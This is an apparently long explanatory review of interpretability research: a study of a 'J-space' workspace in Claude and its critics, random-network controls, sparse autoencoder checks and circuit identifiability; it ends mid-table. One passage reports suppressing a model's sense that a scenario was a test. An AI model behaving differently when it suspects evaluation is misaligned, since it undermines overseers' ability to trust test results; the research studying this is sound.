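These experiments measure how much the model was holding, which may be far less than it could hold. In a test of human memory, people try to keep every item, but here the model only had to read the list. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a language model's workspace doesn't need to maintain information, because attention heads can return to any earlier word. A low count may therefore mean only that the model didn't need to hold more.

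Researchers could test for a limit by asking a model for the total number of legs on several animals that are described but not named, and having it answer without writing down any working. If the workspace has a limit, then beyond a certain number of animals, some should be missing from the J-space and the total should be wrong. Since extra animals also mean extra steps, the researchers would need to compare this with an equally long calculation in which the model never needs to hold more than one or two results at once.

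Gurnee and colleagues also tested what happens when the subject changes, by dividing the list into four blocks of 20 words, each from a different category. Words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them if the category stayed the same, but most disappeared within a few words of a new category starting. This is evidence against simple decay, because the content of the later text mattered more than its length.

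New words may have pushed the old ones out of a limited space, but the old ones could also have disappeared from the readout while there was still plenty of room. The lens finds words that the model is inclined to say, and when a list switches from animals to colours, the model has less reason to say an animal. Researchers could test this by telling the model at the start that it will have to name one of the animals at the end. If the animals then stay in the J-space and no colours are lost, lack of room wasn't the reason the animals disappeared earlier.

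### Holding two things at once

Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing this more directly by asking a model to hold two concepts at once. If the workspace is a limited resource, they wrote, this should cause the kind of interference that people show when they do two tasks at the same time.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test. They told the model to copy a fixed sentence while concentrating on two other things, either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, such as citrus fruits and 3² − 2. Wherever one of the two appeared in the lens's top ten words, they checked whether the other did too. For comparison, they used prompts with only one of the two instructions to estimate how often this would happen if the two had no effect on each other.

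| Pair | Both present | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Gurnee and colleagues describe the model as holding two concepts with essentially no loss in performance, so the interference that Dehaene and Naccache predicted didn't clearly appear in the case they had described. It appeared when one of the tasks was a calculation, and Dehaene and Naccache cite this result in their updated commentary as pointing to a limited capacity. A defender of the limit can say that two concepts fit and a calculation takes up more space, but as with resource theory, this requires a measure of space independent of the interference.

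The interference was also moderate. When the model had only the calculation to do, the answer appeared among the lens's top five words at some point in the response on 95 per cent of trials. This fell to 72 per cent when the model also had to hold a concept. The model was copying a sentence and never wrote the answer down, so these percentages don't measure how often it answered correctly.

It is also unclear how much a model must do to hold a concept. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found that just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. The two concepts may therefore have been present because the prompt named them, whether or not the model was doing anything to keep them there.

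A useful next step would be to have the model hold a number, such as seven, instead of doing a calculation. If seven and citrus fruits share positions as freely as fruits and animals do, the trouble comes from calculating rather than from mixing numbers with fruit. Researchers could then vary the number of steps in the calculation and predict in advance how much each added step will displace the fruit.

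### All or nothing

The theory also predicts how information should enter the workspace. According to Dehaene and Naccache, a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness sets off a sudden, widespread burst of activity in the human brain, which they call ignition. A stimulus at the threshold does this on only some trials. In their first draft, they wrote that Anthropic hadn't shown ignition in the J-space, and they suggested presenting a stimulus at different strengths, such as an image with varying contrast.

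Gurnee and colleagues have since tested ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the initial activations for a country's name with a mixture of two countries:

mixture = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They gradually increased α from 0 to 1, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activations shifted smoothly from one country towards the other. From just over a third of the way through the network, the activations stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other as α increased. When the mixture was most ambiguous, the model tended to settle on one country in some sentences and the other in the rest.

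This result wasn't guaranteed, since the activations could have stayed mixed through every layer. But the activations outside the J-space also became all-or-none, only slightly less sharply and a few layers later. An abrupt switch is therefore not enough to identify a workspace.

The experiment also provides little evidence about capacity. France and China were alternative meanings of a single word, and a model might settle on one of them even if it had room for many other concepts. To test whether the switch reflects a capacity limit, researchers could repeat the experiment while the model holds several other concepts. If those concepts take up limited space, a stimulus should have to be stronger to enter the workspace.

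### A set, a stream or a workspace

In a second commentary, Butlin and colleagues, four researchers who study consciousness in AI, separate three easily confused claims. The weakest is that a model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and use flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, serving many specialised modules and broadcasting the same information to all of them.

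Gurnee and colleagues find strong evidence for the privileged set. In one experiment, on questions like the one about the spider, they used a separate method to find each unspoken concept's representation and split it into two parts, one inside the J-space and one outside it. The part inside accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept changed the answer as expected on 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger part outside worked on only 28 per cent, and on 6 per cent when they also stopped the change from reaching the J-space in later layers.

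The J-space also matters for only some tasks. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The evidence for a unified stream is less clear. Some attention heads are especially good at copying J-space contents from one position to another. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the top 1 per cent of these heads, the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had inserted fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off random heads from the same layers didn't reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues consider this the right kind of evidence, but note that the heads were chosen by their average scores, so each might carry only some of the contents. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know what causes a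 representation to enter the J-space.

A single capacity limit makes sense only if there is a single stream. If the results of calculations and the themes of stories reach the rest of the model by separate routes, counting them together would not measure the capacity of either route.

Gurnee and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate modules, as a full workspace would require. Butlin and colleagues add that without modules, it isn't clear what broadcasting to all of them would mean. They don't object to the term "workspace", but think readers should know that it means less here than in the theory.

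Butlin and colleagues also worry that the lens could miss some of the workspace's contents. It has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, so it might have none for "sheepdog", even if the model uses that concept often. A count based on the lens could be too low for this reason. It could also be too high, since "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may be three separate tokens for one idea. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend the lens to longer words and phrases, so researchers could repeat the list experiment with unrelated phrases to see whether the limit is still about six.

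### Ruling out simpler explanations

The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models. Nanda asks whether the results could have a simpler cause than a shared store for intermediate steps. He considers prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the model first works out "France" and then uses it to find "Paris", swapping "France" for "China" at the intermediate step should change the answer to "Beijing".

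But the model might never take the intermediate step. It could separately work out that the answer has something to do with France and that it is a capital city, and add the two together:

Paris ≈ French + capital city

Swapping France for China would then also produce Beijing, because it would change the first part of the sum. Another possibility is that the directions for France and Paris are similar, so changing one partly changes the other. A successful swap doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

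The timing of the swaps' effects can help show whether France is an intermediate step. If it is, the model must use it before working out Paris, so swapping France should take effect in earlier layers than swapping Paris. If the two directions only reflect something French in general, both swaps should work at about the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier. Nanda regards this as good evidence against both simpler explanations.

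He also found the result for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 persuasive. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, the order the calculation requires. Gurnee and colleagues found the same order using directions they had obtained without the lens, so the lens is unlikely to have created it.

Nanda is less convinced by experiments in which the model writes a long response after researchers change its activations. In one, researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model then wrote that a scenario was a test 3 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent. Removing the directions may have made the model less aware of the test, or it may only have stopped the model from writing those words, which would have affected everything it wrote afterwards.

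None of these arguments depends on limited capacity. Nanda calls what the lens finds a "cognitive space" or "working memory", and expects models to have one because many of their components need to use the same intermediate results. This explains why the swaps work, and would explain it equally well if the store were very large. He also has some doubts about the part of the paper with the capacity estimates, because he suspects some of its results have other explanations or wouldn't hold in other models.

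### Trying it on another model

Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose activations anyone can inspect. They built their lens from 25 texts instead of 1,000.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept on instruction | Moderate success |
| Groups of similar layers | Similar, but less clear |
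| Intermediate concepts in other languages | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Finding the concept that links several clues | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
| Facts that need an intermediate step | Swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Steps in arithmetic | Failed |

The result for facts resembles what the simpler explanations predict. Nanda suggests that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, which may be related by simple addition. That is plausible, and he could check it with pairs that lack such a relation, such as spiders and the number eight. Until someone does, this experiment doesn't show that Qwen uses an intermediate step.

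He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. Either could be true, but the arithmetic results in Claude were among the evidence that had most impressed him. He counts the test with several clues as a success despite its low scores, because his data allowed only one correct answer and related words ranked much higher than others in the examples he looked at. It would be more convincing to score the test with a rule that accepts those related words and was fixed before anyone saw the results.

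*J-Space* describes a smaller trial on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. When the model processed a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34. This shows that the lens can produce a sensible reading in a much smaller model, but the trial used only one sentence, and the author didn't change the activations to see whether the model's answer changed.

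Nanda's list of replicated experiments doesn't include the counts of words in a list or the test with two tasks. Repeating those two experiments on Qwen would show whether language models in general have a capacity of about six unrelated words, or only the Claude model Anthropic tested.

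## Would an interpretability method report a mechanism where there is none?

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what each person was feeling. They divided the scan into small blocks, called voxels, and tested whether the signal in each one changed when a photograph was showing. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 appeared to respond, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

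They had counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 tests. That threshold is strict for a single test, but they ran 8,064, so we would expect about 8,064 × 0.001 = 8 false alarms from noise alone. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or 99.97 per cent. Sixteen active voxels isn't surprising either, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false alarms tend to come in groups.

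The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent, each voxel must pass a threshold of 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less severe corrections, and no voxels remained active under either, even with the threshold relaxed to 25 per cent. In a journal article with the same title, they reported that only 193 of 260 comparable studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made such a correction. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about the problem.

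A statistical correction works for the salmon because its apparent brain activity was only noise. Researchers who study artificial networks can misinterpret an effect that is real and repeatable, and that mistake is harder to fix.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it a "dead salmon" when researchers analyse a system that lacks the mechanism they are looking for but appear to find it anyway. The system is usually a network with random weights, which has the same structure as a trained network but hasn't learned anything. The paper lists examples for most of the main interpretability methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits.

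In the paper's example, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative with better than chance accuracy, using activations from a randomised version of the language model BERT. The random weights might turn "terrible" into one meaningless pattern of activations and "wonderful" into another. The probe could then learn which pattern goes with bad reviews, even though the network itself doesn't represent either word as better than the other. More data would probably make the probe more accurate, so it wouldn't expose the mistake as it would expose a false alarm.

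Researchers had already found this problem with saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that matter most to a network's answer. The maps are usually made by calculating how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output. A map that highlights the ears in a picture of a cat suggests that the network recognises cats by their ears. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of making these maps. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that many of the methods produced nearly the same maps after the team had replaced all of a network's weights with random ones, or had trained it on pictures with shuffled labels.

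The maps also often looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without using a trained network. A network could sensibly rely on outlines, so the maps looked convincing whether or not they had anything to do with the network. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which saliency maps didn't help people predict a network's answers, and another in which they helped only slightly.

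### Comparing a trained network with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that works with almost any method:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on sentences it wasn't trained on.
2. Run the whole method on the trained network and record its score.
3. Replace the network's weights with random ones and run the whole method again, which for a probe includes training a new one. Repeat this with many sets of random weights.
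4. Count how many of the randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one.

If there are B randomised networks and k of them score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

For example, if 4 of 99 randomised networks do at least as well as the trained network, p = (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. The formula adds one to each number because it counts the trained network too. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have a 5 per cent chance of ranking in the top five of the 100 networks. The smallest possible p depends on the number of randomised networks. With 20, it is 1/21, or about 0.048.

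The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks in each. In the first, the film-review task, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. BERT may still have learned something about whether a review is positive. Its advantage over the randomised networks grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might have found it significant. But comparing the probes only with guessing would have greatly overstated the evidence that it did.

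The second task was to identify parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks. The other layers may contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but a probe can get much of it from the words themselves. "Quickly" is an adverb in nearly every sentence, so a probe that recognises the word will usually be right.

The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The paper randomised the model's layers but kept its embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. A probe using the embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 per cent when the probe used the output of the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of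 the network the difference was much too large to be chance. So the trained layers seem to add some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The result also depends on what the paper randomised. The paper kept the trained embeddings, so this comparison tests whether the layers improve on them. To find out whether the model learned any geography during training, a researcher would have to randomise the embeddings as well.

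Shuffling the labels on the film reviews would instead show whether the probe had merely memorised its examples. A probe on a randomised BERT would probably pass this test, because the words in a review do predict whether it is positive. The paper also suggests applying a random rotation to the activations, which mixes the neurons together without losing any information. This takes little compute even for a large model, and it could show whether a finding depends on individual neurons. But it would be useless for a probe that only takes a weighted sum of the activations, because a new probe trained on the rotated activations could undo the rotation and score just as well.

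The paper calls passing the test "a low bar". If a probe passes, training has probably raised its score, but the model still may not use the information the probe found. The improvement may also be tiny. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 82 per cent on the trained network and between 78 and 81 per cent on 99 randomised ones. Then p is 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 randomised networks, even though a probe can be almost as accurate on a network that has learned nothing. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference as well as p.

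One objection is that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper replies that many of the improvements researchers have already made, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies. It doesn't ask for statistical tests in exploratory work, which aims only to generate hypotheses.

### From finding a neuron to predicting what it does

Leavitt and Morcos thought that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition, and they used research on single neurons as another example. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. When Donnelly and Roegiest switched it off, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before, so it did not depend mainly on that neuron to recognise sentiment.

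The neuron did respond to sentiment, unlike the dead salmon, but that doesn't show that the network needed it. Other evidence on whether networks need selective neurons is mixed. Dalvi and colleagues found that switching off neurons that respond to particular linguistic features did more harm than switching off less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that such experiments can't show whether a network has to develop selective neurons in the first place, because the network was trained with those neurons present. In a separate study, they therefore trained networks with a penalty on neurons that responded mainly to one category. The networks didn't need much selectivity, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance.

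Leavitt and Morcos illustrated how to improve a claim about selective neurons by rewriting it several times.

| Strength | Hypothesis | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | Nothing definite, because "foundation" is too vague |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons | Finding none, which is unlikely because some will be selective by chance |
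| Average | If a network needs selective neurons to be accurate, switching them off should make it less accurate | No loss of accuracy |
| Strong | Switching off neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, by more for the more selective neurons | No loss on round objects, or a loss unrelated to selectivity |

The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves by a pattern spread over many neurons. If so, removing that pattern should do more harm than switching off single neurons. Many kinds of damage could cause the loss of accuracy that the average version predicts. The strong version predicts which objects the network will get wrong, and few other kinds of damage would cause those same errors.

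*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) made similar improvements to claims about circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to. The paper introduced tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is located there, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary.

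They tried these tests on six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which people had built into a model by hand, matched the ideal well. The circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Including synthetic circuits helps check that the tests can detect a mechanism when there is one. A test that rejected every circuit would never report a mechanism in a random network, but it would be worthless because it would also miss every real one.

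### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Neurons are difficult to interpret partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept its own direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find these directions. It converts an activation, x, into a long list of amounts, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

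x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a direction, and each z is how much of it is present. Researchers call each direction, together with the inputs that activate it, a feature. The formula resembles the one for the J-space, except that an autoencoder learns its directions instead of taking them from the model's vocabulary.

Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately from only a few directions. It doesn't reward features that mean anything to people, so researchers have to check separately whether the features are meaningful. They usually show a language model passages that activate a feature and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. Then they test whether a language model can use that description to pick out words or passages that activate the feature. With tens of thousands of features, this is much faster than having people read the passages.

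Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each autoencoder, they scored descriptions of 100 features. In many cases, the scores for trained and random models were similar. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer models.

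One reply is that a random network still contains information from its input. If it turns "papers" into roughly the same pattern wherever the word appears, an autoencoder can find a feature for "papers", and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues found such a feature in an untrained model, and one for "tasks" in a randomised model. These features accurately describe what is in the activations, and the only mistake would be to say that the networks had learned them.

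Another of their controls supports this reply. They replaced the embedding of every word with fresh random numbers each time it appeared, so two occurrences of "papers" had unrelated embeddings. The scores fell close to chance, even though the rest of the model kept its trained weights. The scores therefore depend more on each word having a consistent embedding than on the layers being trained.

Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks might create some of the structure themselves. In a simplified experiment, they passed structured data and noise through a small random network. Afterwards, an autoencoder could represent the noise almost as efficiently as the structured data. They don't know which explanation matters more in language models. But there is no reason to expect patterns created only by a random network to match words, so this explanation can't easily account for why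 the features were so easy to describe.

If the reply is right, features in random networks should mostly stand for single words, while some in trained networks should stand for something more abstract. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way.

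High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because features from the model with noisy embeddings also had high entropy, responding to many tokens for no discernible reason. But some features in the trained model both responded to many tokens and had descriptions that worked, and that combination is much better evidence of learning than either score alone. Researchers should still test the combination by choosing a cut-off for each score on one set of models and checking whether the cut-offs separate trained from random models in another set.

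Researchers could also choose concepts that aren't visible in the input. A fork in chess, in which one piece attacks two others, depends on where several pieces are, so a network can't detect it just by recognising a single move. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

### Randomising the autoencoder

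A more recent study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), keeps the trained language model but randomises part of the autoencoder. It first tested autoencoders on artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features; one of the three found only three. The fourth kind, called TopK, found 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was possible.

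In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In one control, they fixed the directions at random values and let the autoencoder learn only when to use each one. In another, they fixed the patterns that determine when each feature is active and let the autoencoder learn the directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" control, they let the directions change but kept them close to their random starting points.

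The soft-frozen autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones. In one comparison, language models correctly used descriptions of a soft-frozen autoencoder's features 88 per cent of the time, and those of an ordinary autoencoder's features 90 per cent of the time. The soft-frozen autoencoders were also about as good for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

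These results are less damaging to ordinary autoencoders than they seem, because the soft-frozen directions weren't very random. Korznikov and colleagues required each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Training could therefore add a learned component of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Activations in this model have 2,304 numbers, so two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2,304 = 0.02. Training can therefore raise a soft-frozen direction's similarity to a concept from about 0.02 to about 0.6.

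The stricter controls show more clearly that learning helps. An ordinary autoencoder accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 58 per cent when the directions were completely fixed and 60 per cent when the patterns that activate them were fixed. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 on editing facts, while those with fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62.

On one common test, however, even completely fixed directions did as well as learned ones. The test picks the single feature that best indicates a concept, such as whether a review is positive, and measures its accuracy. In one comparison, the best fixed feature and the best learned feature were each right 70 per cent of the time. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the autoencoder had 73,728 features to choose from, so some were bound to be related to the concept by luck. Bennett and colleagues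 had a similar problem with voxels, but here a lucky feature can keep working on new examples, because its direction still points towards the concept. Comparing the best learned feature with the best random one would solve this problem, but correcting for the number of features wouldn't.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend these controls for any new kind of autoencoder, and say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not arguing against using them. A simpler check is to train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using a layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only 30 per cent of them were shared. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, rather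 than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

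## What if several explanations pass the same tests?

A mechanism found in a trained network but not in random ones can still have rivals that pass all the same tests. Psychologists faced this problem when two models of memory fitted the same experiment equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to search exhaustively for rival explanations.

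### Two circuits in one network

Their main example was a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which means answering yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An invented network shows how two circuits can both explain this. Let [z]₊ mean z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is what many artificial neurons compute. The network has four inner neurons:

a = [x₁ − x₂]₊, b = [x₂ − x₁]₊, c = [x₁ + x₂]₊, d = [x₁ + x₂ − 1]₊

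output = ½(a + b) + ½(c − 2d)

It answers yes if the output is above 0.25.

| Inputs | a + b | c − 2d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher keeps only neurons a and b, gets the right answer every time, and concludes that the network checks for "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". Another keeps only c and d, also gets the right answer every time, and concludes that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Choosing the simpler circuit doesn't help, because each has two neurons.

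The two circuits are indistinguishable only when judged by the number of right answers, and further evidence can still correct both researchers. If the network relied only on a and b, switching them off should ruin its answers, but it doesn't. Each circuit alone also outputs 0.5 where the full network outputs 1.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inner layers of three neurons each and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test example. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, but some neurons can be read as more than one gate. Neuron c above takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it computes "or" if the researcher counts both 1 and 2 as true, but "and" if only 2 counts as true. They still had an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total, after discarding those in which the gates didn't fit together.

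They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 places in total.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the inner layers went from two neurons to five, and no network had only one reading.

These totals probably exaggerate the number of serious rivals, since a circuit with one idle connection added counts as a new circuit. Networks that had to compute several functions at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models do many things at once, so we can't infer from XOR how many rival explanations they have. But anyone who claims to have found *the* circuit for a task should give a reason to think there is only one.

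### Circuits that change with the data

Researchers can't check every circuit in a language model, so they usually estimate how much each connection affects the output, average this over many examples, and keep the connections with the highest scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the examples and the settings. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

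They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 14, the overlap is 14/26, or about 0.54. They also measured how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| What changed | Average overlap | Answers that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same examples | 0.56 | 44% |
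| New examples from a related dataset | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling did the most damage. This may be because a resample repeats some examples and leaves out others, so it typically contains only about 63 per cent of the originals and is in practice a smaller dataset.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even when the researchers calculated a connection's effect exactly, it varied between inputs by about half its average size. Averaging over 100 inputs would reduce the error to about 5 per cent, but the method has to decide whether each connection is in the circuit, so even a small error can change the decision about any connection near the cut-off. The fast approximations that researchers use on larger models add more error.

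Changing the settings could have an even larger effect. On a task that requires a year later than the one in the prompt, two versions of the same method produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet they performed almost equally well, differing from the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of examples. On another task, two circuits had an overlap of 0.071, but this is weaker evidence because both were poor explanations, giving the wrong answer on 69 per cent of examples.

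The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8. It also notes that unstable results don't prove that several explanations are equally valid, because more data or better estimates might remove some of the instability.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A claim about an algorithm needs a different test from a claim about a circuit. For algorithms, researchers often use causal abstraction, which matches the steps of a simple algorithm to parts of a network's activations. If the match is right, changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network should have the same effect on the answer.

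For example, a language model should complete "Anna and Tom found a map. Tom gave it to" with "Anna". One algorithm for this first works out whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. To test this, a researcher also runs the model on "Anna and Tom found a map. Anna gave it to". The researcher then takes the part of the activations that supposedly records who the giver is and copies it into the first run. If the model uses this algorithm, it should now answer "Tom". The proportion of such swaps that produce the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

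The relevant information may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use a mapping, φ, to rewrite the activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and then reverse the mapping:

new activation = φ⁻¹(some numbers from φ(h₂), the rest from φ(h₁))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the first and second runs. Researchers train φ to maximize the accuracy. In most studies φ is linear, meaning each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

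Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without such a restriction, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is endless, and that each layer's activations identify the input exactly. It also assumes that every layer could produce every answer if it had the right activations, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Most of these assumptions are reasonable for language models, at least approximately.

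Roughly, the result holds because swapping creates combinations that no real input would produce, in which some of the numbers describe one sentence and the rest describe another. An unrestricted mapping can turn such a combination into any activation, including one that makes the model give the algorithm's answer. If any mapping is allowed, "this network carries out this algorithm" means only that some mapping exists. One exists for every algorithm that solves the task, so the claim has no empirical content, however many swaps succeed.

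Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice, reaching 100 per cent accuracy on the task with names using language models with random weights. When nobody swaps anything, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, so the mapping doesn't change the models' ordinary answers. The models still couldn't do the task on their own and gave the right answers only when a researcher intervened, so the mapping must have supplied the solution. Requiring a network to do the task unaided would exclude this case, but the theorem also covers networks that meet this requirement.

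One algorithm, which copied the first of four items, didn't fit. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent whatever mapping the researchers used. They think even their most flexible mapping was too small. This explanation is reasonable, and testing a larger mapping could prove it wrong. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but training may not find it.

### What a restriction restores

The test can fail when the mapping is linear. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of the model's training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability at the task. A flexible mapping with eight layers was nearly perfect even before the model was trained.

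Allowing only linear mappings requires an auxiliary assumption, that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information isn't stored this way. If a linear mapping fails, the network may not be using the algorithm, or it may be using it in a form that the mapping can't capture. In a small network that compared pairs of items, for example, linear mappings did worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but flexible mappings did well in all of them. A researcher who used only linear mappings might conclude that the network no longer kept the intermediate results separate. But success with flexible mappings alone shows very little, because they also scored above 80 per cent on a version of the network with random weights.

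Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible a mapping should be, but researchers can report how accuracy changes with flexibility for both trained and random networks. If a simple mapping works on the trained network and fails on the random ones, the trained network has probably contributed something. If only an eight-layer mapping works, and it works equally well on the random networks, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

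### Fixing the thresholds first

One way to stop an explanation from fitting every result is to decide in advance what counts as failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four thresholds for explaining a small transformer that tracks nested brackets.

| What the explanation had to match | Threshold | Result | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
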